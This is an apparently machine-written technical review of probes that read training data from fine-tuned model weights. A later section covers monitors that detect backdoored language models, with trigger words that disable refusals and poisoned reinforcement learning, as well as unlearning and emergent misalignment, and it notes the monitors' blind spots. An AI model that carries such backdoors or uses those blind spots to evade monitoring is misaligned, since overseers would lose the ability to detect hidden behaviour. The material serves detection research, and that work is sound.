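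As described so far, ProbeX can represent only functions that the full linear classifier can also represent. Its restricted form can still help when only a few hundred models are available to learn from, because it has fewer coefficients to overfit. The final design adds a ReLU, σ, so that each probe vector uₗ contributes Mₗσ(VᵀXuₗ). This lets ProbeX represent functions that no linear classifier can. It still relies on the common ancestor to keep the neurons in the same order across models.

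The researchers train all the parts of ProbeX together, which takes less than ten minutes per layer on one small graphics processor. They train a separate ProbeX for every layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set. On a tree of vision transformers, the length of the encoding e affected accuracy most. The number of probe vectors made little difference up to 256, but larger numbers lowered accuracy markedly. Adding more layers to the encoder also lowered accuracy, probably because of overfitting.

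### The Model Jungle benchmark

To test ProbeX on larger networks, Horwitz and colleagues trained 14,000 models in five trees. They call the collection Model Jungle.

| Part | Models | Method | Training data for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1,000 in each of four trees | Fine-tuning of all weights | 50 random classes from CIFAR-100 |
| SD-200 | 5,000 | LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion | 5 to 10 images from one of 200 categories |
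| SD-1k | 5,000 | LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion | 5 to 10 images from one of 1,000 categories |

The roots of the four classifier trees are ResNet-101, MAE, DINO and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained with labelled images. Horwitz and colleagues chose the settings of each fine-tuning run at random. They trained each classifier for 2 to 9 epochs at one of seven learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0005, with varying weight decay and data augmentation. A successful probe therefore has to find traces of the training data despite differences in these settings. The researchers did not test whether ProbeX could predict the settings themselves.

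For each image classifier, the probe answers 100 yes-or-no questions about which CIFAR-100 classes the model trained on. Half of the true answers are yes, so guessing gives 50%. Each class makes up about 2% of a model's training data. Because the classes are selected at random, the probe can infer almost nothing about one class from another, so it needs separate evidence of each class in the weights. The table compares ProbeX with the full linear classifier and with StatNN's layer statistics. The last row gives ProbeX's scores when *What Linear Probes Miss* repeated the test.

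| Method | ResNet | DINO | MAE | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (StatNN) | 63.1% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 52.2% |
| Linear classifier | 71.3% | 61.4% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| ProbeX | 84.2% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 88.5% |
| ProbeX, repeated | 81.6% | 72.5% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

ProbeX beat both baselines on every tree, and the repeated scores are within three percentage points of the originals. Later probes do even better. Layer statistics scored close to chance on the three transformer trees, probably because they lose too much structure.

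If the probe's errors were split evenly between missed classes and wrongly added ones, at 88.5% accuracy it would identify about 44 of a model's 50 classes and wrongly add about 6 others. At DINO's 70.5%, it would identify about 35 and wrongly add about 15. These accuracies are high enough to help someone search for a suitable model, but too low to establish that a particular model was trained on a particular class.

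The scores also depend on the choice of layer. *What Linear Probes Miss* found that ProbeX was close to chance on some layers. The best layer also differed between MAE and the supervised ViT, even though the two share an architecture. An investigator therefore has to choose the layer separately for each tree, using models whose training data is known.

### Matching adapters to text

A classifier with a fixed list of answers can't name a category outside that list. To avoid this limit for the Stable Diffusion adapters, Horwitz and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and a matching description. They trained ProbeX to turn an adapter's update BA into a vector close to CLIP's vector for the name of the category the adapter learned, and far from those of other categories. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the dot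 product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

The probe classifies a new adapter by comparing the adapter's vector with CLIP's vectors for a list of category names and picking the closest. The list can include categories absent from the probe's training set. The researchers held out 30 categories of SD-200 and 150 of SD-1k to test this.

| Method | SD-200, 170 known | SD-200, 30 unseen | SD-1k, 850 known | SD-1k, 150 unseen |
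|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Layer statistics, linear | 3.0% | 14.7% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Linear classifier | 80.1% | 70.6% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| ProbeX | 97.3% | 89.8% | 29.6% | 50.5% |

The 89.8% accuracy on unseen categories is impressive because many SD-200 categories are animal breeds that look alike. Without the ReLU, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 56.4% on unseen categories, but only from 97.3% to 95.3% on known ones.

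SD-1k is harder than SD-200 because it has five adapters per category instead of 25. The full linear classifier did better than ProbeX on SD-1k's known categories, with 38.2% against 29.6%, but ProbeX led by 16 points on unseen categories. ProbeX scored higher on unseen categories than on known ones, probably because there were 150 names to choose from instead of 850. A later probe identified 98% of both known and unseen categories from the same adapters, so ProbeX's low scores on SD-1k are not due to a lack of information in the weights.

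An investigator who has some labelled adapters from the 30 unseen SD-200 categories doesn't need the categories' names, and can assign a new adapter the category of its nearest neighbour. This method was 83.3% accurate with raw weights and 91.3% accurate with ProbeX's vectors. But the raw comparison was fragile. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the researchers averaged the distances to the two nearest adapters in each category, while ProbeX's rose to 93.3%.

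Deciding whether an adapter belongs to one given category, with no alternatives to compare, was harder. ProbeX's AUC ranged from 0.698 to 0.792, depending on how many neighbours the researchers used. Raw weights gave an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. ProbeX is therefore much more reliable at choosing the best category from a list than at detecting that none of them fits.

In preliminary experiments on the image classifiers, the text matching worked for known classes but did not generalize to unseen ones. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that it works better on Stable Diffusion because of that model's cross-attention layers, which combine the image being generated with the text prompt. The ten best layers for SD-200 were all of this type.

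The gradient formula may explain this. The best layer was a query matrix, which processes image features. Attention compares each query with keys computed from the prompt, so the error signal for a query is a weighted sum of those keys. The columns of the matrix's total change therefore lie in the span of vectors derived from text. An image classifier has no prompt, so its weight changes have no such link to text. This link also means that the probe may not be detecting only the images. Each fine-tuning run used a prompt based on a template such as "a photo of a", and if the prompt also named the category, the trace could come partly from the words.

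Stable Diffusion was also trained with CLIP's text encoder, which could make CLIP an unusually easy target. Horwitz and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with two other text encoders. Accuracy on the 30 unseen categories was 86.0% with OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, and 56.4% with BLIP-2, which has a different design. They describe the method as robust to the choice of encoder. Both scores are far above the 3.3% expected from guessing, but accuracy was 33 points lower with BLIP-2 than with CLIP, so the choice matters a great deal.

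### New trees and coverage of Hugging Face

ProbeX does not generalize to new trees, so each tree needs its own probe. Training one takes minutes but requires many models from that tree with known training data. In Model Jungle, 70% of each tree's models were available for training the probe, or about 700 for each classifier tree. Few public trees are likely to have as many, because most released models declare no dataset.

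Trees can share part of a probe with some loss of accuracy. Shin and colleagues used a later design than ProbeX and gave each of the four classifier trees its own probe vectors and projection but a common encoder. Average accuracy on raw weights fell from 85.8% to 82.9%. Most of the loss was in the MAE tree, where accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.4%.

Horwitz and colleagues argue that one probe per tree is practical because a few large trees dominate Hugging Face. They analyzed about 250,000 models whose documentation named a base model. The 20 largest trees contained half of these models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models contained over 70%.

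These percentages leave out every model without a declared base. Hugging Face hosted about 800,000 models at the time, so 70% of 250,000 is about 22% of the total. The true share could be much higher, since many of the other models may have undeclared ancestors. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that models with no recorded relatives were far more likely to have no model card, so the count is least informative about the models that most need a probe.

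Model Jungle also lacks language models, which make up many of the models in large trees. It contains only image classifiers and image generators. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* mapped 63,000 documented models and found that almost a third belonged to a single connected group of language models. Language models are also far more likely to be merges of several models, which have more than one parent and so don't fit the definition of a tree.

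An investigator can often find a model's tree without documentation, because the weights of models in a tree stay close to their ancestor's. Horwitz and colleagues grouped the Model Jungle models by the distances between their weights in one layer and recovered the trees perfectly. Shin and colleagues repeated the test on 2,988 models from the three vision transformer trees, which share an architecture, and also made no errors. In both tests, every model belonged to a known tree. A method that assigns each new model to the nearest known tree would misplace a model from an unknown tree, and the investigator would then apply the wrong probe.

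## Measuring the change from the ancestor instead of the raw weights

ProbeX uses 128 probe vectors for a 768 × 768 matrix, so the responses show how the matrix acts along at most 128 independent directions out of 768. Two models that differ only in the other directions produce identical responses.

For example, suppose the only probe vector is u = (1, 0). The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 5) both give the response (1, 3), because u selects the first column and the matrices differ only in the second. No encoder can tell the two models apart from this response, however much training data it has. *What Linear Probes Miss* proves that such pairs exist whenever there are fewer independent probe vectors than input dimensions. Training can still point the probe vectors in useful directions, so the proof does not show how much this reduces accuracy in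 practice.

### Four views of a weight matrix

*What Linear Probes Miss*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced MVProbe, which adds three more ways of multiplying probe vectors by a weight matrix. Two of them use Gram matrices, which are tables of dot products. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of columns i and j of W, and WWᵀ contains the dot products of the rows. The table shows the result of applying each view to the two matrices above, with (1, 0) as the probe vector.

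| View | What it records | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | How closely each output neuron's incoming weights match u | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Wᵀu | How closely each input neuron's outgoing weights match u | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| WᵀWu | How similar the input neurons are in their outgoing weights | (10, −1) | (10, 15) |
| WWᵀu | How similar the output neurons are in their incoming weights | (5, 1) | (1, 3) |

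All three added views separate the matrices. In the WᵀWu row, for example, the values −1 and 15 are the dot products of the two columns in each matrix. But the Gram views cannot replace the linear views, Wu and Wᵀu, because W and −W have the same Gram matrices even though their linear responses have opposite signs.

MVProbe learns 128 probe vectors for each view. Gram responses involve products of weights, so they differ in scale from linear responses. MVProbe therefore standardizes each response by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, then combines the four views into one prediction. The Gram views need little extra computation, because MVProbe can calculate Wᵀ(Wu) without building WᵀW.

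Reordering neurons also affects the views differently. Suppose P reorders the output neurons and Q the input neurons, so that W becomes PWQᵀ. PᵀP is the identity, so WᵀW becomes QWᵀPᵀPWQᵀ = QWᵀWQᵀ, which depends only on the order of the input neurons. Similarly, WWᵀ becomes PWWᵀPᵀ, which depends only on the order of the output neurons.

| View | Output neurons reordered | Input neurons reordered |
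|---|---|---|
| Wu | Same values in a new order | Different values |
| Wᵀu | Different values | Same values in a new order |
| WᵀWu | No change | Different values |
| WWᵀu | Different values | No change |

For the first matrix, swapping the output neurons leaves WᵀWu at (10, −1), but swapping the input neurons changes it to (5, −1). Each view therefore changes under one of the two reorderings, and MVProbe depends on a common ancestor just as ProbeX does.

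On the ResNet tree of the Model Jungle benchmark, *What Linear Probes Miss* reports 92.2% accuracy for MVProbe, 81.6% for ProbeX and 87.2% for ProbeX with four times as many probe vectors. MVProbe scored 90.4% with its Wu view alone, so the other views added only 1.8 points. MVProbe's standardization, encoder and training settings probably account for much of the difference from ProbeX. The extra views mattered more on the transformer trees. On DINO, accuracy was 72.5% with ProbeX, 74.2% with MVProbe's Wu view alone and 78.3% with all four views.

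The Gram views made the biggest difference for Stable Diffusion adapters. On one layer, the two linear views together identified the training category of 13.6% of SD-200 adapters from known categories, while all four views identified 88.8%. WWᵀ was the more useful Gram view there. Its responses were more similar for adapters of the same category than for those of different categories, with an AUC of 0.989, while the AUC for WᵀW was 0.500, no better than guessing.

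LoRA's random starting weights could explain this contrast. The weight change is W = BA, so each of its rows is a combination of the rows of A, and training usually starts with A random and B at zero. If each run drew its own A, two adapters for the same category would differ on the input side for reasons unrelated to their data, even if they shared a base model. WᵀW preserves that difference, but WWᵀ = BAAᵀBᵀ mostly removes it, because it depends on A only through the dot products between A's rows, which are similar for any two large random matrices.

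### Subtracting the ancestor

Shin and colleagues offer a different account of what these probes detect. Every model in a Model Tree has weights W = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is the ancestor's matrix and Δ, the displacement, is the sum of the model's fine-tuning updates. W₀ cancels when two models in the tree are compared, so they differ only in Δ. Their displacement probe, DSProbe, keeps the design of MVProbe but replaces W with W − W₀, WᵀW with WᵀW − W₀ᵀW₀, and WWᵀ with WWᵀ − W₀W₀ᵀ.

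Subtracting the same matrix from every model adds no information, so any benefit must come from making the differences between models easier to learn from. Those differences are small. In the layers that Shin and colleagues probed, the average of a tree's fine-tuned matrices differed from the ancestor by only 1.6 to 4.0% of the ancestor's size. MVProbe standardizes responses that come mostly from the ancestor, so the effect of fine-tuning remains a small part of the result. DSProbe subtracts the ancestor first, so standardization enlarges the change from fine-tuning.

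Scale is probably not the whole explanation. Shin and colleagues also tested the Wu view alone, without standardization, and subtracting the ancestor still raised accuracy on all four trees, by 0.6 to 3.3 points.

Subtracting the ancestor's weights W₀ from the model's weights W makes sense only if the neurons are still in the ancestor's order. If a developer shuffled a layer's output neurons before releasing the model, W − W₀ would compare unrelated neurons. WᵀW − W₀ᵀW₀ would still be correct, because reordering the output neurons does not change WᵀW, but shuffling the input neurons would make it incorrect.

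### What a change in the Gram matrix records

The change in a Gram matrix has a direct connection to what the network learns. For a layer z = Wh, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product ghᵀ of the error signal and the layer's input. Let d = Wᵀg, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the input h. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the new Gram matrix is

(W − ηghᵀ)ᵀ(W − ηghᵀ) = WᵀW − η(dhᵀ + hdᵀ) + η²(g·g)hhᵀ.

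Now imagine that gradient descent could adjust the input itself, moving h to h − ηd. The matrix hhᵀ, which records how the input's features vary together, would change by

−η(dhᵀ + hdᵀ) + η²ddᵀ.

The two changes have the same first term. When η is small, the terms in η² hardly matter, so the change in WᵀW shows how the layer's input features would have to change to reduce the loss. The same calculation for WWᵀ gives −η(gzᵀ + zgᵀ), which describes the layer's output features.

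The 2 × 2 layer from the earlier gradient example starts as the identity matrix, with h = (1, 2), g = (−2, 1) and η = 0.1, so d is also (−2, 1). The shared first term has rows (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.4). The change in WᵀW has rows (0.45, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.2), while the change in hhᵀ would have rows (0.44, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.39). The match is rough because the step is large. With η = 0.01, the shared term is ten times smaller and the remaining terms are a hundred times smaller.

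Over a whole fine-tuning run, these steps add up to WᵀW − W₀ᵀW₀, which DSProbe measures. The raw matrix WᵀW also contains W₀ᵀW₀, which reflects the ancestor's training and is the same for every model in the tree.

Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, derived the relation for WᵀW and tested how much of learning it captures. They trained three-layer networks on four image datasets while removing the part of each gradient that leaves WᵀW unchanged to first order. The networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary training on three datasets and fell slightly short on CIFAR-100. The predicted change in WᵀW correlated at 0.98 with the actual change, compared with 0.71 for one based on an earlier theory. These experiments support the link between Gram matrices and learning, but they used small networks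 trained from scratch, and Cha and colleagues did not use the Gram matrices to identify training data.

The derivation does not explain why Gram views work so well on LoRA adapters. The change in the Gram matrix is W₀ᵀΔ + ΔᵀW₀ + ΔᵀΔ, where the two terms containing W₀ are first-order in Δ. A probe that reads only the adapter has Δ = BA but not W₀, so its Gram view contains only the second-order term, ΔᵀΔ.

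### Learning what to subtract

Fine-tuned models can have more in common than their ancestor. For example, all the classifiers in a Model Jungle tree learned from small CIFAR-100 photographs, so part of the change may be the same whichever 50 classes a model learned. Shin and colleagues therefore replace the ancestor's weights, W₀, with a learned reference, W*. They start with the mean of the tree's training models and adjust it together with the probe to improve the predictions. All four views use the same W*, which adds 1 to 2% to the probe's parameters.

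Training moves the learned reference, W*, in whatever direction improves predictions, which need not be towards anything the models have in common. W* is therefore not an estimate of the ancestor. On the supervised ViT tree, its distance from the ancestor grew during training from 1.8% to about 3.8% of the ancestor's size.

The table compares choices of what to subtract, using the Model Jungle task of deciding which of 100 classes each model trained on. The last two rows are for a control that adds a learned constant to the responses and leaves the weights unchanged. All results are averages over five training runs of the probe.

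| What the probe subtracts | ResNet | DINO | MAE | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MVProbe) | 91.1% | 77.9% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| The ancestor (DSProbe) | 96.8% | 77.9% | 83.8% | 95.9% |
| The learned reference | 97.3% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 96.5% |
| A random matrix of the ancestor's size | 91.2% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| The mean of the training models | 95.4% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 95.5% |
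| Nothing, with a free offset starting at zero | 91.1% | 77.7% | 78.5% | 92.6% |
| Nothing, with a free offset starting from the mean | 96.7% | 78.5% | 83.3% | 94.9% |

On ResNet, subtracting the ancestor cut wrong answers per model from about nine in 100 to about three. Averaged over the four trees, this step provided three quarters of the total gain, and learning the reference provided the rest. The learned reference also let the probe use fewer probe vectors. On ResNet, it matched the accuracy of MVProbe with 6 vectors per view instead of 128. It needed 24 for the supervised ViT, 32 for MAE and 96 for DINO.

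DINO is the exception, since subtracting its ancestor made no difference overall. When Shin and colleagues tested the views separately on this tree, the Wu view improved by 1.2 points, but the WᵀW and WWᵀ views became 0.5 and 1.7 points worse. This counts against the feature-learning explanation, which predicts that changes in the Gram matrices are especially informative. The Gram views may have become worse because the DINO models had moved furthest from their ancestor on average, so a large shared change remained after the subtraction. Consistent with this, both Gram views did better than their raw versions once the probe used the learned reference.

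For Stable Diffusion adapters, BA is already the displacement, so Shin and colleagues could test only the learned reference. On SD-1k, the learned reference raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0% for known categories and from 97.1% to 98.5% for unseen ones. On SD-200, its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers never fitted the probes, including MVProbe, to adapters from the "unseen" categories, but they used some of those adapters to choose which saved version of each probe to keep, so the categories were not entirely new.

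### What the controls rule out

Subtracting a random matrix with the same overall size as the ancestor changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, raising it on some trees and lowering it on others. The gain from subtracting the ancestor therefore does not come from subtracting just any large matrix.

Subtracting the mean of the training models worked about as well as subtracting the ancestor. It was worse on ResNet, better on MAE and within half a point on the other two trees. Shin and colleagues point out that the mean equals the ancestor plus the average displacement, so subtracting it removes the ancestor too. The result suggests that subtracting the ancestor helps only because it removes the large component that all the models share.

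The free offset tests whether the benefit comes from giving the probe more parameters. Since (W − W₀)u = Wu − W₀u, subtracting a reference is the same as adding a constant to each response, so a probe that can learn any constant could in principle reproduce the subtraction exactly. But an offset that started at zero brought no consistent improvement, and accuracy on MAE fell by almost three points, so extra capacity alone does not explain the benefit.

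When the free offset started from the responses of the mean model, it recovered more than half of the learned reference's gain on every tree and about 90% of it on ResNet. Shin and colleagues conclude that the reference has to be defined in the weights, because W* still did better on all four trees, but its advantage was only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Most of the benefit depends on giving the probe a good starting point that it does not reach through training alone.

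The last control concerns the Gram views. If they help because they separate matrices that linear views cannot, then products of three or four copies of W should help further. Shin and colleagues prove that each additional order can reveal new differences up to a limit set by the size of the matrix and the number of probe vectors. For a 768 × 768 matrix and 128 probe vectors, that limit is order 1,281. They added third-order views to MVProbe and compared it with a version that had the same number of views but no new orders. The version with third-order views was 1.3 points better on ResNet, equal on the supervised ViT, and worse on MAE and DINO. Adding fourth-order views gave no consistent benefit either.

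The number of matrices a view can separate is thus a poor guide to how useful the view is. This is consistent with the feature-learning explanation but does not confirm it. A direct test would measure how the features of the Model Jungle models changed during fine-tuning and compare those changes with the Gram displacements.

### When the ancestor is unknown

A reference W* can be learned without the ancestor's weights. Initializing W* at the mean of the training models instead of at the ancestor changed accuracy by at most 0.32 points, while initializing it with a random matrix lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points. The investigator therefore needs to know which models share an ancestor, but not which ancestor it is.

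Distances between weights can often supply this grouping because separately trained foundation models lie far apart, as *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* explains. Horwitz and colleagues clustered models using a single layer, which takes less than five minutes for up to 10,000 models.

Shin and colleagues clustered the models in the DINO, MAE and supervised ViT trees using k-means, which repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its items. The clusters matched the true trees exactly in every layer and run, even when they built the clusters from the training models alone and assigned the other 895 models to the nearest centre. The trees were well separated, since the smallest distance from a model to another tree's mean was 1.7 to 3.6 times the largest distance from a model to its own tree's mean.

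This was an easy case because the researchers told the algorithm that there were three trees, and each tree contained about a thousand models. On a public repository, an investigator would not know how many trees there were, and many of them would be small.

Grouping errors hurt the probe's performance. Shin and colleagues replaced some of each tree's training models with the closest models from the other trees, then tested the probe on correctly grouped models.

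| Share of wrong models | DINO | MAE | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| 5% | 76.5% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 75.5% | 80.1% | 92.0% |

With 5% of models grouped wrongly, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, which put DINO below MVProbe's 77.9% on correctly grouped models. With 10%, all three trees fell below MVProbe's scores. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody tested MVProbe with the same errors, but it suggests that an investigator who is unsure of the grouping could lose all the accuracy gained by using a reference.

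### One encoder for several trees

Subtracting the ancestor's weights also reduces the loss of accuracy that Shin and colleagues found when four model trees shared one encoder. The encoder holds about 96% of the probe's parameters, so sharing it greatly reduces the total number of parameters. But when the probe uses raw weights, the shared encoder receives responses that mostly reflect four unrelated ancestors.

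| Probe input | Separate encoders, mean accuracy | Shared encoder, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Change from the ancestor | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| Change from the learned reference | 89.1% | 87.6% |

The learned reference roughly halved the accuracy lost by sharing one probe across trees, to 1.4 points. With it, the shared probe was more accurate than four separate probes on raw weights and used 38.7 million parameters instead of 137.4 million. Each additional tree would add about 1.3 million parameters, compared with 34.9 million for a separate probe.

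The shared encoder was trained on labelled models from all four trees. The experiment shows that trees can share parameters, but not that a probe can work on a tree without labelled models. A new tree would still need its own probe vectors, projections and reference, and Shin and colleagues did not test whether a trained encoder would reduce the number of labelled models needed to fit them.

### Untested cases

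Shin and colleagues tested only image models of moderate size. They consider language models the most promising next step because language models have much larger weight matrices and many fine-tuned descendants.

Their derivation assumes plain gradient descent with small steps, and they leave long training schedules and adaptive optimizers such as Adam as open questions. In runs longer than those in Model Jungle, the neglected η² terms can accumulate over more steps. Adam's updates are not outer products of error signals and inputs, so the first-order formula does not apply to them as it stands.

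This method is also untested on models trained in several stages, where it is less clear which earlier model to subtract. If a developer fine-tunes a model on one dataset and then on another, subtracting the original ancestor leaves the sum of both changes. Subtracting the intermediate model would isolate the second change, but the developer may not have released that model.

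## Reading the fine-tuning of language models from weight differences

The displacement probes for image models were trained on hundreds of labelled models in each tree. Such collections are rare for language models, so several methods start from a single model's displacement, or weight difference, ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ is now a matrix of the public base model. These methods try to work out how ΔW changes the model's behaviour.

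### Singular value decomposition of a weight difference

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are v₁, v₂ and so on. For an input h, the fine-tuned layer's output differs from the base layer's output by

ΔWh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

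Each vᵢ is therefore an input pattern, and uᵢ is what the layer adds to its output when the input matches that pattern. The singular value σᵢ scales this addition.

In the earlier 2 × 2 example, training on dataset A changed the layer by a matrix with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4). Its decomposition has one part, with σ₁ = 1, v₁ ≈ (0.45, 0.89) and u₁ ≈ (0.89, −0.45). The vector v₁ points along the training input (1, 2), and u₁ points along (2, −1), the direction the output had to move to reach the target.

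If many training examples share an input pattern and require the same change in the output, the outer products that gradient descent adds to the layer's weights accumulate into one strong component. This could happen when a trigger phrase appears in hundreds of examples that all teach the same hidden behaviour. Unrelated examples change the weights in many different directions, so their contributions are spread over many weaker components.

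However, the parts may not correspond to separate things the model learned. Training the same layer on both datasets changes it by a matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), whose singular values are both 1. Any two perpendicular input directions then give a valid decomposition, so SVD can't identify the real training inputs, (1, 2) and (2, −1). Singular values are rarely exactly equal in practice, but SVD can also mix behaviours of similar strength, and it always returns perpendicular directions, even when the behaviours overlap.

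### Monitoring activations along weight directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the top directions to detect when a language model shows behaviour it learned in fine-tuning. In each layer, they decompose the changes to the two matrices that add the outputs of attention and the feed-forward block to the residual stream, the running total of activations passed from layer to layer. They keep the 20 strongest output directions uᵢ from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.

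The method finds these directions in the weights, then uses them to monitor activations. As the model processes a request, the method measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. It flags the request if any value falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include that value.

This rule needs no examples of bad behaviour, and its false alarms become rarer over time. If ordinary requests arrive in random order, the nth request has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that request is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million requests this limit is about 0.26%.

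Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that disable refusals and on models that had undergone "unlearning", which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or abilities.

| Fine-tuning | Relevant requests flagged | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, five trigger types | 100% for four types, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
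| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful answers | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The paper summarizes the backdoor results as 93 to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", that were also common in ordinary requests. Detection was much better with other trigger words. On the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests. BEAT, which only runs the model, caught at most 32% of them at a false-positive rate of 2%.

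Subtracting the base model mattered here too. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others. In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a post about the work, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method assumes SVD gives the right directions and cannot handle superposition, where a network stores several features in overlapping directions.

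These figures are rates per request, not per model. The monitor can reveal a backdoor only when someone sends a request that contains the trigger, so a lack of alerts is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

To learn about fine-tuning more generally, the researchers passed a million conversations through the released models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 then described what the conversations at either end of each direction had in common. Its descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a follow-up test of 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

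OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could compare the directions with it. Three directions matched prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the data, but none matched political content, which made up 1.7 to 3.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much. The lack of a matching direction is therefore weak evidence that a topic was absent from the training data.

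### Comparing a weight difference with a known trait

Investigators who already know which trait they are looking for can build a direction for it in weight space. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite. The trait's direction is the first copy's weights minus the second's, w = θ₊ − θ₋. The cosine similarity between w and the weight change from another fine-tuning run indicates whether that run moved the model towards the trait.

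The researchers applied this to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave much more widely. Apart from what they call "a few weird cases", similarity to an "evil" direction distinguished training runs on such data from control runs. The test did not require a prompt that made the model misbehave.

They doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number would be very useful in practice. The direction may also capture only the kinds of misbehaviour that people can recognize and demonstrate in training examples. It would miss misbehaviour that comes from a model's reasoning during use rather than from a trait that training reinforced.

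### A preregistered study of 38 LoRA adapters

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tests whether the decomposition alone can show what an adapter was trained to do. Paul set the hypotheses and success criteria in advance, then made adapters for the query and value matrices in all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Many were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes one response more likely relative to another.

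| Group | Adapters | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised training on responses that people preferred, with various random seeds |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO towards the more harmful response, for 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO towards the less helpful response, for 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Calculated from activations, without gradient descent |
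| Sycophancy steering | 4 | Calculated in the same way and held out for testing |
| Pilot adapters | 4 | DPO, from an earlier experiment |

Paul described each matrix's update, BA, with three kinds of spectral feature. Magnitude features include the largest singular values and the overall size of the update. Shape features include stable rank and a similar measure, effective rank, which is e^H, where H is the entropy of the singular values after dividing each by their sum. Singular values of 3, 3 and 3 give an effective rank of 3, while 3, 1 and 1 give about 2.6. Direction features compare the top output directions with those of an average healthy adapter.

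A logistic regression on these features separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00. It also scored 1.00 on all six pairwise comparisons among the healthy, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering groups. Direction features had by far the largest coefficients. In a pilot with six adapters, magnitude had failed to separate the two DPO groups, with an AUC of 0.275.

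Paul also used principal component analysis on the complete updates of the DPO adapters to find the directions along which the adapters varied most. The first component separated the two DPO groups perfectly and barely correlated with the number of training steps. The second component correlated with the number of steps but did not separate the groups.

The paper gives two sample sizes for this analysis, 14 adapters in the methods and 18 in the results. The two main DPO groups together contain 14 adapters, and adding the four pilot adapters would make 18. The reported p-value of 0.01 for the second component's correlation of 0.589 fits 18 adapters, since 14 would give about 0.03. The analysis therefore probably included the pilot adapters, although the paper says its primary analyses did not use them.

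### How much the perfect scores show

The test sets were tiny, with two to five adapters per class. The test set for the two DPO groups had three adapters from one group and two from the other, which makes six pairs with one adapter from each group. A random ranking would put all six in the right order one time in ten.

This also weakens Paul's conclusion that query matrices show that something changed while value matrices show what kind of change it was. In this comparison, AUC was 0.50 with query features (three of six pairs ranked correctly), 0.83 with value features (five of six) and 1.00 with both (all six). The 95% interval for the query-feature AUC ran from 0 to 1.

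A second problem is that the adapters within a DPO group may not be independent. The paper does not say whether adapters with different step counts came from separate runs or were snapshots of a single run. Even separate runs would be closely related, because they all used seed 42, the same settings and 200 training examples. A 300-step run would probably pass close to the final weights of a 150-step run. The eight inverted-harmlessness adapters also cover only six step counts, so some could be near-copies of each other.

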